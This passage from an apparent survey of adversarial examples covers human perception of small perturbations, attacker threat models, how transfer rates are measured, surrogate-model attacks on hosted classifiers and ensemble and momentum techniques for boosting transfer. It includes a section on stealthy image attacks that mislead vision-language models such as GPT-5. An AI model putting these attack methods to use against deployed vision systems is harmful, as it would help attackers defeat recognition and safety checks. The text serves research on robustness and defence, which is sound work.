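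Many of the same researchers later identified weaknesses in this experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). The perturbations were larger than usual and may have hidden parts of the image that people needed. Even without a time limit, 50 people sorting the cats and dogs made errors on 13.5% of the adversarial images, compared with 8.9% of the controls, so hidden detail may explain part of the original effect.

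The researchers therefore ran three new experiments, each with about 390 people, using budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels and no time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a named object.

In one experiment, both versions of the image showed the named object, such as a cat, with one perturbed towards the networks' "cat" class and the other away from it. Another used a photograph of something else, perturbed towards "cat" in one version, with the same perturbation mirrored left to right in the other. The last perturbed a photograph of, for example, an omelette towards "cat" in one version and "truck" in the other, and asked people sometimes for the more cat-like image and sometimes for the more truck-like one. Varying the question rules out the explanation that people were just picking the sharper or more distorted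 image, because they would then have picked the same one whichever question they were asked.

In all three experiments, people's choices leaned in the direction the networks predicted, by an average of roughly 3 to 7 percentage points. Larger budgets produced a stronger lean. With a budget of only 2 levels, people in the cat-and-truck type of experiment chose the image that matched the attack 52% of the time. A neural network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

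The mirrored perturbations are further evidence that a norm is a poor measure of perceived distortion. A perturbation and its mirror image have the same norm for every p, but in a separate test people judged the unmirrored version to be more distorted. The researchers checked that this difference did not explain people's choices.

In these experiments, small perturbations influenced people's choices. Even at 2 levels, people did not split evenly between the two versions, as they would have if the versions were indistinguishable. But the effect is tiny, and it appears only because both pictures show the same object, so people can't use the object to choose. When people classified single images, they made few mistakes even at 16 levels. So at the budgets most experiments use, perturbations are generally imperceptible in the weakest sense, that a person would still see the same object.

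Whether people can guess how a network will label an image is a separate question. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone found that people often could, for images ranging from television static to photographs and 3D objects. Dujmović and colleagues disputed this in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). They found that agreement between people and networks was weak, varied a lot between people and images, and fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and possible answers. Some people seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Many of the images in this dispute look plainly strange, so the dispute has little bearing on perturbations of a few brightness levels.

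### Do attackers need to hide the change?

Gilmer and colleagues argue that research on defences has concentrated on a restriction that few real attackers face. They sort attacks by what the attacker has to preserve:

| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact appearance of a given input | No convincing example found |
| The content of a given input | Streaming a boxing match without permission while avoiding copyright detection |
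| An ordinary appearance | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and human guards |
| A message or function, in any form | Spam and malware |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People watching a pirated boxing match will put up with cropping or a thick border. Spammers design their images from scratch, so there is no original to compare them with.

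Attacks on physical objects support this argument. Kurakin and colleagues, who introduced the basic iterative method, found that printed adversarial images could still fool a classifier through a camera, despite changes in lighting. The stricter senses of "imperceptible" hardly matter in this setting, because a camera changes most pixel values by more than one level and nobody is comparing the print with the original.

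Brown and colleagues' adversarial patch is a conspicuous printed pattern that makes a classifier label an image as a toaster. They optimised it to work from many viewpoints and did not try to hide it. Elsayed and colleagues remark that the patch looks a little like a toaster.

Gilmer and colleagues describe the real stop signs altered by Evtimov and colleagues as far from subtle, and add that making one takes more skill than covering a sign up. A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs sometimes blow over. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle attack may go unnoticed for longer and be easier to deny. But an attacker who cannot hide the change can still make it.

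They also point out that an attacker may not need to change anything. If a model makes mistakes on ordinary images, an attacker can submit such images until one is misclassified, and many defences against small perturbations increase the number of these mistakes. Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with his colleagues in a separate passage. He argues that, for security, the number of errors matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. Images made with the fast gradient sign method occupy zero volume in the space of possible images, yet most undefended networks misclassify them. He suggests weighting accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack by how often attacks are likely. In one comparison reproduced in the paper, a defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least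 7.1% of the time.

The main defence of small budgets is that they provide a clear test. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the norm budget in their 2014 paper as a toy problem, hoping its solutions would carry over to harder problems. Goodfellow, who is one of Gilmer's co-authors, still regards work on small perturbations as useful basic research. The other co-authors do not object to this work as long as researchers do not present it as security research.

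Defences against one kind of change have not carried over well to others. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best MNIST defence of the time, which Madry and colleagues had trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.3. An attack that changed only the background, leaving the digit easy to read, reduced its accuracy to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six attempts. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) cites evidence that models hardened against L∞ changes still fail on small rotations and shifts.

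Passing a small-budget test is therefore poor evidence that a model is secure, but failing one is more informative. If a change of one brightness level alters a model's answer, the model has made an error, because two pictures that look the same should get the same label. This is true even if no attacker would bother with such a change.

### How visible are attacks on vision-language models?

Attacks on vision-language models often use budgets of 16/255, partly because larger perturbations transfer better. Yao, Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, measured how visible these attacks are. They call an attack stealthy if people see no artefacts in the image and the model's answer reads like a normal one, with no warning that something is wrong with the picture.

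Each attack starts from a source image and tries to make the model describe a different target image. The paper's own method, Progressive Semantic Infusion (PSI), has no fixed limit on the total change to each pixel. PSI adds some noise to the source image, then removes it using a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in steps. At each step, PSI nudges the image towards the target's features. It also uses information from the source to keep the result looking like the original.

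Yao and colleagues compared PSI with seven earlier attacks, using LPIPS and BRISQUE. BRISQUE estimates how natural an image looks from its pixel statistics, without the original, and lower scores are better. The researchers also asked each model for a 30-word description and had a language model check the descriptions for warnings such as "neural artifacts". The last column of this table, calculated from their results, gives the share of successful attacks on GPT-5 that produced a warning. It leaves out three attacks that succeeded on GPT-5 less than 10% of the time.

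| Attack | Limit on the change | BRISQUE | LPIPS | Successes with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | L∞, 16/255 | 68.32 | 0.478 | 54% |
| FOA | L∞, 16/255 | 50.37 | 0.217 | 25% |
| M-Attack | L∞, 16/255 | 47.68 | 0.209 | 26% |
| AdvDiffVLM | No fixed norm limit | 22.59 | 0.214 | 32% |
| PSI | No fixed norm limit | 22.14 | 0.192 | 20% |

AnyAttack's LPIPS score is more than twice M-Attack's, although both had the same budget. Yao and colleagues conclude, as Sharif and colleagues did for classifiers, that an L∞ limit is a poor proxy for visibility. The measures also sometimes disagree. AdvDiffVLM's images look nearly as natural as PSI's by BRISQUE, but a larger share of its successful attacks drew warnings. PSI did best on all three measures, though its lead over M-Attack on LPIPS is small. These scores are automatic, and one weakness is that LPIPS itself depends on a neural network.

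A smaller budget makes an attack harder to see but less effective. In a version of PSI that replaced the diffusion model with an ordinary L∞ budget, reducing the budget from 16/255 to 12/255 improved the BRISQUE score from 51.49 to 42.45 but lowered the success rate on GPT-5 from 75.5% to 65.5%.

Some of these perturbations contain recognizable shapes. When Yao and colleagues amplified the changes that several attacks had made to a photograph of shoes, giraffe-like patterns appeared, because the target image was a giraffe. In another example, AnyAttack left a horse-like outline over the source image, and GPT-5's response mentioned an overlaid horse. The researchers count this attack as successful but not stealthy. However, a person can see the outline too, so it is doubtful that GPT-5 made a mistake.

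## Transferability: what the first measurements showed

How often adversarial examples transfer depends on what researchers count. The basic measure is a transfer rate for a pair of models, the surrogate s and the target t. An attacker alters every image in a set using only s, then shows the altered images to t. For an untargeted attack, the rate is

T(s → t) = (number of altered images x′ with fₜ(x′) ≠ y) / (number of altered images),

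where fₜ(x′) is the target's label and y is the true one. The order of the pair matters, because examples built on s may fool t much more often than examples built on t fool s. For a targeted attack, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 ImageNet classifiers, uses the share of altered images to which t gives the attacker's chosen label.

Adversarial examples can transfer between models that differ only in design or in their random starting weights. They can also transfer between models that learned from separate images or use different learning methods, such as a neural network and a decision tree. A perturbation can also transfer between inputs, when the change that fools a model on one photograph fools it on others.

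### What to count

Suppose a target misclassifies 100 of 1,000 clean images. After an attack built on another model, it misclassifies 250, including the original 100, and 30 of those 100 now have a different wrong label. Random noise of the same size causes 180 errors, and an attack with full access to the target causes 500. All of these figures describe the same experiment:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
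|---|---|---|
| All errors | 250/1,000 | 25% |
| Errors on images the target first got right | 150/900 | 17% |
| Changed labels | (150 + 30)/1,000 | 18% |
| Errors beyond those from noise | 25% − 18% | 7 points |
| Share of the white-box rate | 25%/50% | 50% |

Counting all of a model's errors on adversarial examples, including those it would make without an attack, makes an inaccurate model look easy to fool. Idika and Akturk (2021), in *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models*, counted the mistakes that three networks made on altered versions of 500 CIFAR-10 images. The least accurate network had a test accuracy of 66.6%, so it would probably have mislabelled about 167 of the images without any attack, compared with about 71 for the most accurate network, which had a test accuracy of 85.9%.

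Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* by testing only images that all of their networks classified correctly. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. When their targets differed in robustness, they also divided the transfer rate by the target's white-box rate. A target that resists even direct attacks will have a low transfer rate whichever surrogate the attacker uses, and the division partly corrects for this.

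Wang and colleagues warn that an untargeted attack with a perturbation budget of 16/255 may succeed by damaging the image, so that several models fail without sharing any particular weakness. Their main test therefore uses 4/255. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) recommends plotting the success rate against the full range of distortions instead of testing only a few levels.

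Comparisons between attacks are hard to interpret if their perturbations differ in size. Idika and Akturk found that attacks limited by L∞ norm transferred better than those limited by L2 norm, but they set both limits to 1.0. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so an L∞ limit of 1.0 allows an L2 norm of up to 55. The L∞ attacks also altered the images more visibly, and their larger perturbations probably explain much of the difference in transfer.

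### Networks trained on separate images

Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits in half to test whether adversarial examples depend on a particular training set. They trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. A and C had the same design, while B had larger hidden layers. Each network misclassified about 2% of clean test digits.

The researchers then altered the test digits until the surrogate got all of them wrong, using the smallest perturbations their search could find. These averaged about 0.06 per pixel value, or 15 brightness steps. In a second version, they kept the direction of each perturbation but scaled it up to 0.1, or about 26 steps. The table gives the target's error rate in each case.

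| Surrogate → target | Same training half? | Smallest distortion | Scaled up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | Yes | 26.2% | 98% |
| B → A | Yes | 6.25% | 96% |
| A → C | No | 5.9% | 43% |
| B → C | No | 5.1% | 22% |
| C → A | No | 8.2% | 27% |
| C → B | No | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise of similar size | – | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

At the smallest distortion, 5% to 8% of the examples fooled a network trained on the other half. Noise of about the same size caused errors on 2% to 3% of digits, so the attack added only about three to six errors per hundred digits.

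The scaled-up examples are much stronger evidence of transfer. Making the perturbations about two-thirds larger raised the error rate between networks trained on different halves of the data to between 22% and 50%, while the error rate from noise hardly changed. The perturbations must therefore have pointed in directions that also affected the other network's output.

The jump probably occurs because the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate only just crosses its decision boundary. If the target's boundary lies slightly further away in the same direction, the target still gives the right label. The results from B to A fit this explanation well. Only 6.25% of B's examples fooled A at first, but 96% did after scaling, so nearly all of the perturbations had the right direction but were too small.

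At the smallest distortion, training A and B on the same digits improved transfer from A to B but not from B to A. A's examples fooled B 26.2% of the time, compared with 8.2% for C's, but B's examples fooled A slightly less often than C's did. At a distortion of 0.1, examples transferred much better between A and B in both directions.

*Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that saving an image rounds its pixel values, which can erase a minimal perturbation, so that the image no longer fools even the surrogate model.

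Transfer depends on perturbation size on ImageNet as well as on MNIST. Liu and colleagues found that ImageNet perturbations averaging less than 2 brightness steps could fool the surrogate but transferred poorly. At about 23 steps, close to the larger size in the MNIST test, 61% to 95% of examples transferred between their networks.

Szegedy and colleagues also compared six models trained on the full MNIST training set, three of them linear. Examples made for a linear classifier with very strong regularisation transferred best, causing error rates of 34% to 76% in the other five models. These examples also had the largest distortion, at 0.14, but the size of the distortion alone cannot explain the error rates. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused errors on only 3% to 5% of digits in the three models with hidden layers.

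The examples built on the three models with hidden layers had almost no effect on the same linear classifier. It misclassified 21% to 25% of them, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training digits. Without that clean error rate, the results would look like substantial transfer.

### From one learning method to another

All six of those models used weighted sums, with or without hidden layers. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested whether adversarial examples also transfer between models that work in very different ways. They compared five methods on MNIST:

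- a deep neural network;
- logistic regression, which converts weighted sums of the pixel values into probabilities;
- a linear support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the training examples;
- a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to pixel values;
- nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training images.

They first tested transfer between models trained with the same method. They divided the training digits into five separate sets of 10,000, trained one model per method on each set, and built adversarial examples from the 10,000 test digits. More than 94% of examples transferred between every pair of logistic regression models, and at least 49% transferred between deep networks. The other three methods were somewhat more resistant, but none was immune.

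These rates are much higher than the 5% to 8% in the 2013 experiment, but the perturbations were also much larger. Papernot and colleagues tuned each attack until it fooled the model it was designed against on nearly every digit. For the deep networks and logistic regression, they used the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.3, which lets every pixel value change by about 76 brightness steps. Changes of that size are easy to see and nearly ten times as large as a budget of 8/255 allows.

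The transfer matrices do not include results for random noise. In the 2013 results, which offer a rough substitute, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused error rates of up to about 23% in linear classifiers and 5% in networks. The transfer error rates of 94% and 49% are much higher, so the size of the perturbations is unlikely to be the main reason they transfer.

To compare transfer between methods, the researchers trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 training digits. They used ε = 0.25 for the fast gradient sign method and adjusted the support vector machine attack to make a similar total change to the image. They could not do the same for the decision tree attack, whose perturbations were only about a tenth as large.

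The deep network was the hardest model to fool, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on the surrogate, and the decision tree was the easiest, with rates from 47.20% to 89.29%. Each range covers a whole column of the matrix, including examples tested on the model they were built for, so the highest values may not be cases of transfer. The lowest values may reflect the weaker attack on the decision tree. An error rate of 0.82% is not evidence of transfer, because good digit classifiers have about the same error rate on clean images.

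Logistic regression, a much simpler model than the deep network, was the better surrogate. Its adversarial examples fooled the support vector machine 91.43% of the time and the decision tree 87.42%. The deep network's examples did better only against the deep network itself, which is not transfer. In the 2013 experiment, a linear classifier had also produced the most transferable examples, but with the largest perturbations. In this experiment, the total change was similar for both surrogates, so perturbation size does not explain logistic regression's advantage.

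A vote among all five models offered only partial protection, as the ensemble still misclassified 44.14% of the adversarial examples built using logistic regression. The results support the claim that transfer is common but depends heavily on the pair of models. This is weaker than the hypothesis of Papernot and colleagues that transfer would be consistently strong across learning methods.

The paper also defines its measure inconsistently. Its formula counts every image whose label changes, but its text describes the share of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies. The two measures are nearly equal for an accurate target but can differ for a less accurate one, as in the example of 1,000 images above.

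### One perturbation for many images

In all of these experiments, the attacker computed a new perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one fixed perturbation that would work on most images. For a classifier f, a universal perturbation v has to satisfy

‖v‖ ≤ ξ  and  P(f(x + v) ≠ f(x)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where P is the probability over natural images x, ξ is the budget and 1 − δ is the share of images whose label should change. With δ = 0.2, for example, v must change the label of at least 80% of images.

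The researchers built v up from zero over a set of 10,000 ImageNet training images. For each image, they added the current v and checked whether the label changed. If it did not, they used DeepFool to find the smallest further change that would carry the image over the boundary, and added that change to v. If v then exceeded the size limit, they replaced it with the nearest perturbation within the limit. A later addition can undo the effect of v on an earlier image, so they went through the set several times, until v changed enough labels.

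They tested the universal perturbations on 50,000 ImageNet validation images not used in the search. With an L∞ budget of 10 brightness steps, the perturbations changed the predicted labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of the images, depending on the network. A perturbation built for GoogLeNet from only 500 images still changed the predicted labels of more than 30% of the validation images, although ImageNet has 1,000 classes and probably at least half of them were missing from the search.

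Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then added each network's perturbation to images and tested them on five other networks. The table gives the share of labels that changed.

| Network used to build the perturbation | Same network | Other five networks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
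| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

A perturbation's success rate on its own network poorly predicted how well it transferred to others. VGG-19's perturbation had the lowest success rate of any perturbation on its own network, but it changed more than half of the labels on every other network. Transfer rates were highest between VGG-F and CaffeNet and between VGG-16 and VGG-19.

Dividing each transfer rate by the target's white-box rate changes some of the comparisons. VGG-16's perturbation fooled CaffeNet (55.8%) and GoogLeNet (56.5%) at about the same rate. But CaffeNet was much easier to fool with its own perturbation than GoogLeNet was with its own, so the transferred perturbation achieved 60% of the white-box rate on CaffeNet and 72% on GoogLeNet.

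These figures count all changed labels, including any that change from wrong to right, so they are not error rates. They are still well above what random noise would produce. On CaffeNet, a random perturbation with an L2 norm of 2,000 (pixel values from 0 to 255) changed 10% of labels, compared with 85% for a universal perturbation with the same norm. The perturbations in the table could have nearly twice that L2 norm, because the limit was on their L∞ norm instead. But the researchers estimate that random noise would need an L2 norm of about 20,000 to change the label of a typical image.

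Universal perturbations work because different images share some weak directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest successful perturbation for each of many images and found that these lay mostly within a small set of directions. A random combination of the 100 most important directions changed the labels of nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for ordinary noise of the same length. A given network also has more than one universal perturbation. Processing the search images in a different order produced perturbations that looked alike but pointed in very different directions.

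Training a network on such perturbations helped only a little. After the researchers fine-tuned VGG-F on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, they computed a new universal perturbation for it, which changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7% before fine-tuning. When they repeated the procedure, the rate was 80.0%.

### What the early studies left untested

Most of this evidence came from simple tasks with small images. Liu and colleagues noted in 2016 that researchers had examined transfer mainly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The work on universal perturbations extended the evidence to large ImageNet networks, but only for untargeted attacks.

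Nobody had shown that an attacker could make another model give a chosen label. Szegedy and colleagues designed their search to reach a particular label on the surrogate, but in their transfer tables they counted any mistake by the target. If the surrogate labels an altered 3 as an 8 and the target labels it as a 5, that counts as a success. Universal perturbations tended to push images towards a few dominant labels, but the attacker did not choose those labels.

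The attacker in these experiments also knew a lot about the training data. Networks trained on separate halves of MNIST shared no images, but both halves came from one collection with the same format and the same ten labels. Papernot and colleagues attacked commercial services without knowing how those services built their classifiers, but they had supplied the MNIST digits used to train the Amazon classifier. Someone attacking a real product may not know what images it was trained on or even which labels it can return.

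## Attacks on models that cannot be inspected

Companies that sell image recognition as an online service usually keep the model's weights and training data secret. A customer sends an image and receives a label, sometimes with a probability. An attacker with only this access cannot compute the target's gradients. They can either build adversarial examples on a surrogate model and rely on transfer, or send the service many slightly different images and use its answers to guide the attack.

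### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

An attacker who has no suitable surrogate can train one on labels that the target outputs. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) developed this approach in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* for attackers who see only labels, not probabilities.

The attacker first collects a few realistic inputs, such as 100 handwritten digits, and records the label that the target gives each one. This is enough to train a rough surrogate, which the attacker then uses to pick further inputs worth asking about. For every input x in the current set S, they add a copy moved a short distance λ along the signs of the surrogate's gradient:

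S′ = S ∪ {x + λ sign(∇F(x, y)) : x ∈ S},

where F(x, y) is the surrogate's score for the label y that the target gave x. The attacker asks the target to label the new inputs, retrains the surrogate on the larger set, and repeats the process. Each round doubles the set, so 100 digits become 6,400 after six rounds. The attacker then builds adversarial examples on the surrogate with an ordinary white-box method and sends them to the target.

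Querying the target on every possible input is infeasible, because even at the size of an MNIST digit there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images. Papernot and colleagues also tried using random noise to pick the extra inputs, but the surrogates did not learn to imitate the target, probably because noise does not resemble digits. Following the surrogate's gradient produces inputs where its output changes quickly, which is where it needs more labels to match the target.

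The surrogate's accuracy matters less than how close its decision boundaries are to the target's. In a test on a network that recognised 43 kinds of German traffic sign, the least accurate surrogate (60.12%) produced adversarial examples that transferred at least as well as those from surrogates with 71.42% accuracy.

Some learning methods are easier to imitate than others. In their companion paper on transfer between methods, Papernot and colleagues trained neural networks to copy five kinds of digit classifier. The copies agreed with four of the targets on about 77% to 83% of test digits, but with the decision tree on only 48%. Support vector machines trained as surrogates for a deep network matched its labels about 12% of the time, little better than guessing among ten digits.

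The first paper concludes that the surrogate's design has a limited effect on transfer, but its results are more mixed. With ε = 0.4, transfer to a digit network ranged from 43.48% to 75.74% across nine surrogate designs, and the best surrogate had the same design as the target. An attacker who guesses the target's design badly can therefore get a much lower transfer rate, at least at this ε.

### Digit classifiers on commercial services

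MetaMind, Amazon and Google each offered a service that trained a classifier on a customer's data and then used it to label new inputs. Papernot and colleagues uploaded the MNIST training digits to all three services and attacked the resulting classifiers without seeing inside them. The targets were therefore classifiers that the researchers had created for the experiment, not products that other people were using.

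MetaMind's service took 36 hours to train a deep network that was 94.97% accurate. The researchers trained a surrogate starting from 150 MNIST test digits and used it to build adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3. The MetaMind network misclassified 84.24% of them. This success might have depended on how closely MNIST's test digits resemble its training digits, so the researchers wrote 100 digits of their own on a laptop trackpad and started again from those. The new surrogate was only 67% accurate, but the MetaMind network still misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples built on it.

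For Amazon and Google, they tried both neural networks and logistic regression as surrogates. The table gives the share of 10,000 adversarial examples that each service misclassified, again with ε = 0.3.

| Queries used to train the surrogate | Amazon, network surrogate | Amazon, logistic surrogate | Google, network surrogate | Google, logistic surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
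| 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

For the surrogates trained with 2,000 queries, the researchers periodically reversed the direction of the step λ and, after the first few rounds, extended only a random sample of the inputs. Over ten rounds, this sampling reduces the number of queries from 102,400 to 3,600.

These rates show that an attacker can succeed without knowing the target's design, but the conditions favored the attacker. At a budget of 0.3, the changes are easy to see. The Amazon and Google classifiers also each misclassified about 8% of clean digits. Amazon's documentation indicated that its classifier used logistic regression, and in the earlier tests more than 94% of adversarial examples transferred between logistic regression models. The 96% rate on Amazon is therefore roughly what one would expect, and it is weak evidence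 about larger networks that classify photographs.

The attacker also could not choose which wrong label the network gave. At ε = 0.25, the MetaMind network labelled 89% of the altered 3s as 8s, and as ε increased, it labelled most digits as 4s or 8s, regardless of their true class.

An attack that uses a surrogate can succeed more often than a direct one. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network on adversarial examples with ε = 0.15 and then attacked it with ε = 0.3. The fast gradient sign method fooled it 10.12% of the time using the network's own gradients, but 38.54% of the time using a surrogate's. They call this gradient masking. The defence had made the gradients near the training images uninformative without moving the decision boundary far enough away. Training with ε = 0.3 instead reduced the surrogate attack's success rate to 1.31%.

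### Making another network give a chosen label

The attacks on hosted classifiers were untargeted and used small images. Liu and colleagues studied both untargeted and targeted attacks on five large ImageNet networks: ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used 100 photographs, so each percentage point in their results represents one image. For the targeted attacks, they chose a label for each photograph by hand, with a meaning very different from that of the true label.

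As the previous section reported, most of the untargeted examples fooled another network when the root-mean-square change was about 23 brightness steps. Random noise of the same size caused errors on only 14% to 33% of the photographs. When the change was between 1 and 2 steps, at most 16% of adversarial examples transferred.

Similarity of design was a poor predictor of transfer between models. Adversarial examples built on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 83% of the time, slightly more often than those built on the other two ResNets.

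The targeted results were much worse. An example built to make one network return a chosen label nearly always worked on that network, but made another network return the same label at most 4% of the time. With larger perturbations of about 31 steps, the highest rate was still only 5%. The rate never exceeded 11%, even when the researchers counted every case where the chosen label was among the second network's five most likely.

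Networks tend to share some errors, but a label that the attacker picks in advance is rarely one of them. When an untargeted example fooled two networks, they gave the same wrong label 13% to 40% of the time, even though 999 wrong labels were possible.

Liu and colleagues then built each example on four networks at once and tested it on the fifth. If pᵢ is the probability that network i gives the chosen label, the attack minimises

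−log(α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + α₃p₃ + α₄p₄),

where the weights αᵢ are equal and add up to 1. The table compares this ensemble attack with the best single surrogate for each target. The two targeted attacks used perturbations of about the same size, roughly 30 steps, while the untargeted attack needed only about 17.

| Network attacked | Chosen label, best single surrogate | Chosen label, other four together | Any wrong label, other four together |
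|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 5% | 38% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 2% | 46% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 95% |

The perturbations in the two targeted columns are similar in size, so the improvement must come from using several networks. The three ResNets were also the easiest to attack, and each had two similar networks among its four surrogates. GoogLeNet had none, so its 11% is probably a better guide to attacks whose surrogates differ substantially from the target.

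The ensemble attack did not always succeed even on the four networks used to build the examples. VGG-16 gave the chosen label 97% to 99% of the time when it was one of the four, but the other networks did so only 63% to 90% of the time. The loss depends on the average probability of the chosen label across the networks, so a high probability from one network can make up for a low one from another.

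### Clarifai

Clarifai differed from the hosted digit classifiers because the company had trained the model itself. Liu and colleagues did not know its design or training images, and its labels differed from the thousand ImageNet labels. They sent it the 100 clean photographs, which it labelled correctly, and then the adversarial versions. They did not use any of its answers to improve the attack.

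Most of the untargeted examples misled the model. Of the targeted examples built on four networks, 76% produced labels unrelated to the true one and 18% produced labels close in meaning to the one the attackers had chosen. For targeted examples built on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. For a photograph of rose hips with the target "stupa", a Buddhist monument, the model returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". For a photograph of broccoli with the target "hamster", it returned "bird", "bright" and "texture", which were wrong but not close to the target.

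The 76% figure probably overstates transfer. The perturbations averaged about 30 steps, and slightly weaker random noise made the five ImageNet networks err on 21% to 45% of the photographs, so some of Clarifai's errors may have come from image degradation rather than transfer from the surrogates. The 18% figure is stronger evidence of transfer, because random noise never produced the chosen label on any of the five networks. However, the researchers judged which labels were "close", and 18 photographs is a small number.

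### Why a stronger attack can transfer less

Many-step attacks nearly always beat the single-step fast gradient sign method on the network whose gradients they use, but they can do worse on other networks. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) tested untargeted examples built on Inception v3 with a budget of 16/255. The single-step method fooled Inception v3 72.3% of the time and a related network, Inception v4, 28.2% of the time. A ten-step attack fooled Inception v3 every time but Inception v4 only 22.8% of the time. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that stronger attacks typically transfer less.

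In tests by Dong and colleagues, the more steps the plain attack took, the less often its examples fooled other networks. They explain this by comparing an attack to training. A model that overfits has learned details of its training data that do not hold for new data. Similarly, an attack that takes many steps can exploit details of the surrogate's loss that other networks do not share.

If this explanation is right, methods that reduce overfitting in training should also improve transfer. Building examples on several networks is like training on more data. A perturbation that exploits a quirk of one network has little effect on the others, so the combined loss favours changes that work on all of them. Liu and colleagues combined the networks' probabilities. Dong and colleagues combined the logits instead, and found this worked better than combining probabilities or losses.

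Momentum makes each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one:

gₖ₊₁ = μgₖ + ∇J(xₖ)/‖∇J(xₖ)‖₁,  xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α sign(gₖ₊₁).

Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm stops one with unusually large entries from dominating the total. Transfer was best with μ at about 1, which adds up all the gradients so far. If the entries for one pixel value over three steps are 3, −1 and 2, the plain attack brightens the pixel, darkens it and brightens it again. With momentum, the running totals are 3, 2 and 4, so the attack brightens it every time. Dong and colleagues argue that this steadier path is less likely to end in a small region where the surrogate is wrong and other networks are right.

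The paper also mentions a less interesting explanation. In the three-pixel-step example, the plain attack ends one step from the original and the momentum attack ends three steps away. Both attacks have the same L∞ budget, but momentum uses more of it, and larger perturbations transfer better. Momentum also did clearly better when the comparison was repeated with an L2 budget. But every step in that test was one-tenth of the budget or a similar fixed fraction, so an attack that kept changing direction would still have finished well inside the limit. The test therefore does not distinguish between the two explanations.

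*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) extends the same idea. It samples several points near the current image, along the previous gradient direction, and adds their gradients to those from earlier steps.

In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) borrowed a different method from training, where engineers often crop, resize or rotate images so that a network does not memorise them. At each step of the attack, with probability p, they enlarged the image by a random amount, padded it with zeros to a fixed size, and computed the gradient from the result. Earlier work had shown that such transformations can make an adversarial example harmless. A perturbation that survives them cannot depend on the exact position of every pixel, and Xie and colleagues suggest that this makes it more likely to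 work on a network with a slightly different decision boundary. They left testing this explanation to later work.

Raising p increased transfer but reduced success on the surrogates themselves, as one would expect if the transformations prevent overfitting.

The table shows how often each technique fooled Inception v4 in the paper that introduced the technique. The surrogate is Inception v3, except for the ensembles, which combine Inception v3 with two other networks. For the ensembles, the figure without the technique is the best result from any one of the three networks.

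| Technique | Budget | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 16/255 | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Random resizing and padding | 15/255 | 14.8% | 35.5% |
| Momentum, resizing and padding | 15/255 | 14.8% | 63.9% |
| Ensemble of three networks | 16/255 | 22.8% | 61.0% |
| Ensemble of three, both with momentum | 16/255 | 62.1% | 81.2% |

Momentum and resizing together did much better than either alone, so they address at least partly different problems. An ensemble without momentum did about as well as a single surrogate with momentum, but it needs more computation and access to more networks.

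All of these methods were much less effective against networks trained on adversarial examples. With a single surrogate, even the combination of momentum and resizing fooled three such networks at most 35.2% of the time. When Xie and colleagues built examples on six networks and tested them on the seventh, the rates rose to between 39.4% and 44.6%. But two of the three targets were versions of Inception v3 with similar training, so the surrogates for each of those two included a near-copy of the target.

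### Attacks that only query the target

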